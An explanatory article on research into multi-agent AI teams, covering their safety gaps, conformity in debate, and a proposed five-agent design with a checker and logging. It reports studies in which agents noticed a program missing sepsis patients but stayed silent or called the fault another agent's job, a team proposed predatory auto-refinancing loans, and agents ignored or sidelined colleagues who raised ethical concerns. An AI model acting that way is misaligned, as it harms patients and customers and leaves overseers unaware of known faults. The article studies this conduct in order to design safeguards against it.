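The group chat nearly closed the gap for Mythos Preview on the sepsis task but did not help Opus 4.6. The safety lead alone hardly helped on the news task. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable approach, although it closed only about two-thirds of the gap on the news task.

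Reviews by specialists, the other coders or the manager didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions concerned the safety of the whole program. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible didn't help either, and neither did requiring coders to report problems to the manager. Reporting may have achieved little partly because the manager could read files but not edit them. The safety lead, by contrast, was responsible for finding problems and could also fix them.

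The researchers attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw that the program was missing patients but said nothing, or said that fixing it was another agent's job. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

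Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16 percent on the news task, where the result was not statistically significant. The explanation is therefore much better supported for the sepsis task. The researchers also observed the behaviours without controlling them, and the model that labelled the transcripts already knew how each run had ended. The safety document, by contrast, seems to have made agents more cautious within their own parts, but it did not make them test more.

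The study builds on earlier work by an overlapping group, Shen, Zhu and colleagues. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* found that teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents in all 12 tasks. When a simulated bank asked how to earn more from loans, a single Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory. A team of copies proposed finding people in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller with Opus 4.5 on the consulting tasks.

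Srinivasan and colleagues repeated those consulting tasks with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, the team's proposals then scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. All the models in the follow-up were Anthropic's, so designers using other models should repeat the comparison.

The safeguard involves a tradeoff, because safety and business goals conflicted in both software tasks and safer programs generally earned lower business scores. A safety lead that can edit every file could also break any of them, and the experiments did not test one that was wrong. A sensible division is to let the lead agent plan and assign work, give a different agent the power to correct the whole product, and write down which requirements neither may compromise.

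### How to protect disagreement

Making agents more stubborn is a poor way to protect dissent, because stubborn agents also reject good advice. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested ways to help models resist a unanimous group that was wrong. Nearly every method that worked also made models accept fewer corrections when the group was right, including one the researchers had designed to avoid this problem. The exception, asking the model to reason before answering, improved both kinds of decision, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer.

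That condition may explain why step-by-step thinking reduced both harmful and beneficial revision in Qu and colleagues' experiment, where small models were asked many questions they couldn't answer. Similarly, Soffer and colleagues found that larger models conformed significantly less than smaller ones when they reasoned first, but not when they answered immediately. Reasoning takes extra computation and time, and it protects an agent only if the agent can reason well about the subject.

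**Independent answers.** Collecting every agent's answer before any discussion adds almost no computation, since the agents have to answer anyway. The designer can then test whether discussion improves the answers enough to justify the extra computation. *The Cost of Consensus* found that teams of ten small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) when they debated as when each agent reconsidered alone, and were no more accurate. Conformity was high even when each agent read only two peers. The vote also missed right answers that some agents had found. In the worst case, the share of questions that at least one agent got right was 32 percentage points higher than the share the vote got right.

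In a typical debate, the prompt labels one answer as the agent's own and the other as a peer's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels and presented the two answers in random order as the opinions of two agents. With the labels, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the peer's answer in 80 percent of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19 percent. Without them, it adopted the peer's answer in 51 percent and kept its own in 49 percent. In relative terms, harmful revisions (from a right answer to a wrong one) fell by 64 percent and beneficial revisions fell by 15 percent.

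Choi, Zhu and Li found that labelling answers biased models towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test. In Batra and colleagues' study, models instead preferred an answer labelled as their own. The direction of the bias may depend on the prompt's wording. Hiding the labels is useful in either case, mainly because it makes an agent's decisions depend more on the content of the answers, but it didn't noticeably improve accuracy.

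Hiding names could also hide an expert. When the researchers gave one agent the role of a doctor, hiding roles made the others follow it a third less often, but they also followed a general assistant a third less often when roles were hidden. The two were about equally accurate, so the doctor was not a real expert. If one agent has a much better record, a designer can hide the names and still give its vote more weight.

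**Changing the order.** *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends blind voting, a varied speaking order and a "devil's advocate" who argues against the group. It gives no measured effect for the first two. Shuffling finished answers did not significantly change accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Shuffling takes no extra work and keeps one agent from always having the best position, but a designer shouldn't expect better answers from it.

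**Agents should give evidence with every claim.** Estornell and colleagues varied what their leader could read. It usually did best when it saw both the agents' reasoning and their final answers. Reasoning alone was usually more useful than answers alone, except on the reasoning puzzles, where answers were more useful. But reasoning gives the leader more text to read, and long text can persuade without being right, as meaningless filler did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A short claim with a test that anyone can run is therefore better than a long argument.

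**Calibrated confidence.** Rescaling agents' confidence scores takes little compute and makes the scores match the agents' accuracy more closely, but Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't show which agent a group should follow.

**A right to object or stop work.** Kwak tested a leader that asks for minority objections and records them before the team decides. Accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher than in a discussion without a leader. With Llama 4 Scout, the situational leader scored another 5 points higher, so reopening a question can help more than recording an objection. None of these experiments gave ordinary agents the power to halt the work. The closest case tested was the safety lead, which had the power to make repairs. A right to stop work could also let one mistaken agent block everyone, so a stop should require evidence and end once another agent has checked the claim.

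A more ambitious approach controls who can influence whom as the debate develops. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tested one such method, DEAR, with Qwen3-8B. Compared with ordinary debate on a set of mathematics problems, DEAR reduced the share of cases in which a right minority gave in to a wrong majority from 51.4 to 18.3 percent. It also raised the share in which a wrong minority accepted a right majority's answer from 73.9 to 82.5 percent, and accuracy from 76.3 to 85.0 percent. If this also works for stronger models, a group can avoid the usual trade-off between resisting errors and accepting corrections.

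### A plan for five agents

Suppose five agents maintain an online shop's software. Each time something breaks, they have to find the cause, repair the fault and release the repair. The group needs a common judgement about the cause but can divide the repair work, so diagnosis and repair need different rules.

1. Collect 200 past faults with known causes. Have all five agents diagnose each one alone, then compare a vote on their answers, a discussion without a lead and a discussion with one.
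2. Choose the agent with the best record at planning repairs as lead, and a different agent with a good record at finding errors as checker. The other three are workers.
3. For each new fault, have every agent reason privately and submit a cause, its evidence and a test that could prove it wrong. The harness then posts all five answers together, without names and in random order.
4. Run the proposed tests. Let the agents answer once more, and take a vote. The lead has one vote, like everyone else.
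5. Let the lead divide the repair. Every worker receives the customer's original report and a page stating what the finished software must do.
6. Before release, the checker runs the whole shop on realistic orders and may change any file. Any worker may hold the release once by submitting a failing test, and the hold ends when the checker has dealt with it.

The trial in step 1 needs a rule for deciding whether a difference is real. Suppose the vote gets 150 of the 200 causes right, and a discussion with a lead corrects 20 of the wrong answers but changes 12 right answers to wrong ones, for a total of 158 right. Chance often produces a difference of up to about twice the square root of the number of changed results, which here is 2 × √32, or about 11. A gain of eight is therefore too small to justify the lead. The designer can keep the cheaper vote or test more faults.

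The log should record each agent's private answer, its first public statement, its final answer and the true cause once known. It should also record instructions and whether agents followed them, who tested the whole product, what they found, who repaired it, every hold, and the number of tokens used. Private answers matter because an agent may keep its disagreement to itself. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) proposes a model that uses two quantities to explain when a team gains from discussion, the rate at which agents withhold dissent and how accurate they are alone. Both can be estimated from conversation logs.

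| What the log shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| Discussion repairs no more votes than it spoils | Decide causes by a vote on the private answers |
| Discussion works as well without the lead | Keep the lead out of the diagnosis |
| Agents disagree privately but agree in the chat | Count the private answers, and discuss only after posting them |
| One agent wins as often when it is wrong as when it is right | Require a test result before anyone switches to its answer |
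| Agents notice a fault in the whole product and nobody repairs it | Check the checker's permissions and instructions, then try another agent in the role |
| Most failures begin in the lead's plan | Replace the lead, or have a worker compare each plan with the customer's report |
| Most holds turn out to be groundless | Let the checker reject a hold if it can't reproduce the failing test |

The designer should make one change at a time and rerun the team on faults not used to choose it. Researchers tested most of these safeguards separately, and often on small models, so two that help individually may add little when combined. A new model in any of the five roles is also a reason to rerun the team, because the same model can have the largest safety gap on one task and the smallest on another.
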